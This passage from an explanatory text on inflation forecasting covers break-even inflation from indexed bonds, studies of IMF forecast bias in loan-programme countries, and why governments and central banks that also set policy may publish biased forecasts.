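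One year is little evidence, however, and break-even inflation is not a pure forecast. Investors may accept a lower return on indexed bonds in exchange for protection against inflation, which raises break-even inflation above what they expect. Break-even inflation may also reflect a peso problem, in which investors allow for an unlikely but much worse outcome. If investors agreed with the analysts' 22.6% but saw some risk of 60% inflation, a break-even rate of 28% would imply a probability of about 14% for 60% inflation. That probability would be only about 6% if 3 of the 28 points were payment for protection, and bond prices alone are not enough to determine how large that payment is.

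Indexed bonds also pay according to the official index, so when Argentina's statistical office was under-reporting inflation, even a perfect market forecast would have been a forecast of the published figure, not of actual inflation.

### The record of IMF forecasts

The IMF publishes forecasts for nearly every country, which makes its forecast errors easier to study. Timmermann (2007), in *An Evaluation of the World Economic Outlook Forecasts*, found the IMF's forecasts about as good as the average private forecast. Private forecasts are a reasonable standard in most emerging economies, though in Turkey a four-quarter average did better.

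Forecasts for countries that borrow from the IMF have a clearer bias. Luna (2014), in *IMF Forecasts in the Context of Program Countries*, studied 103 loan programmes approved between 2002 and 2011. At the start of a programme, inflation in the current year was on average 1.2 percentage points higher than forecast. By the first review, usually three to six months later, the gap had shrunk to 0.5 points, which is not statistically significant. Forecasts for the following year showed no similar improvement. They were 0.4 points too low at the start and 1.5 points too low at the first review, although the difference is too imprecise to show that they got worse.

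Non-compliance does not seem to fully explain the bias, although the forecasts assume that governments carry out the programme. Luna cites a study of 94 programmes by Baqir, Ramcharan and Sahay in which the bias remained after they allowed for economic shocks and for how far governments had complied. Biased forecasts can still be useful. In an earlier study that Luna reviews, Musso and Phillips found that programme forecasts of inflation were systematically too low but still much more accurate than a random walk.

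Researchers disagree about whether the IMF revises its inflation forecasts too little or too much. To test this, they compare each revision with the remaining forecast error. If the IMF raises a forecast from 20% to 26%, for example, it reacted too little if inflation turns out to be 30% and too much if it turns out to be 23%. Koch and Noureldin (2023) found that revisions were too small during the worldwide inflation of 2021–22, a bias that grew and then faded. Aktuğ and Rezghi (2025), in *Asymmetric overreaction*, used data for more than 150 countries and found that revisions were too large, with a stronger reaction to good news than to bad.

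Both findings can be right. The working-paper version, *An Evaluation of World Economic Outlook Forecasts* (2025), reports that overreaction is greatest for variables with low persistence. The inflation of 2021–22 lasted longer than most forecasters expected, and inflation in high-inflation countries often resembles that episode more than the average one. Turkey's central bank, for example, has raised its inflation forecast for the end of 2026 six times in a row.

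### When the forecaster also sets policy

The IMF negotiates its programme forecasts with the borrowing government. Officials told Luna's colleagues that the IMF's team typically arrives with less optimistic figures than the government's and settles on a compromise. Some also said that the IMF could not risk setting off a crisis by publishing a bleak forecast. An internal review of its 2018 loan to Argentina found that it had accepted the government's "preferred macroeconomic projections, which proved too optimistic" (BusinessLIVE's *IMF says programme too fragile for Argentina’s deep structural challenges* (2021)). The 2022 programme repeated part of the mistake, because the IMF's report on the new loan did not include a scenario with worse outcomes even though the IMF considered the risks exceptionally high.

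The problem is most severe when a government maintains a currency peg. If the finance minister publishes a 30% chance of devaluation, people will sell the currency and the chance will rise. The official forecast therefore has to assume that the peg will hold, whatever the minister believes.

A central bank whose forecasts double as targets, as Turkey's long did, may also publish a low figure to hold down wage claims. Suppose inflation would be 30% if nobody paid attention to the bank, and each point by which the official forecast falls below 30% lowers inflation by 0.3 points. A forecast of 20% then reduces inflation to 27%, which is 3 points lower than it would have been but 7 points above the forecast. Only a forecast of 30% would be accurate, and it would have no effect on wages. After several such errors people will pay less attention, and if the effect drops to 0.1 points, the same forecast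 lowers inflation by only 1 point and misses by 9.

Proper scores do not remove this incentive, because an official who wants to influence wages or protect a peg is not trying to get the best score. Luna describes a proposal by Jon Faust to label the IMF's programme forecasts as conditional and pay an outside forecaster for unconditional ones. An outsider would have no programme to defend, but would also know less about the government's plans.
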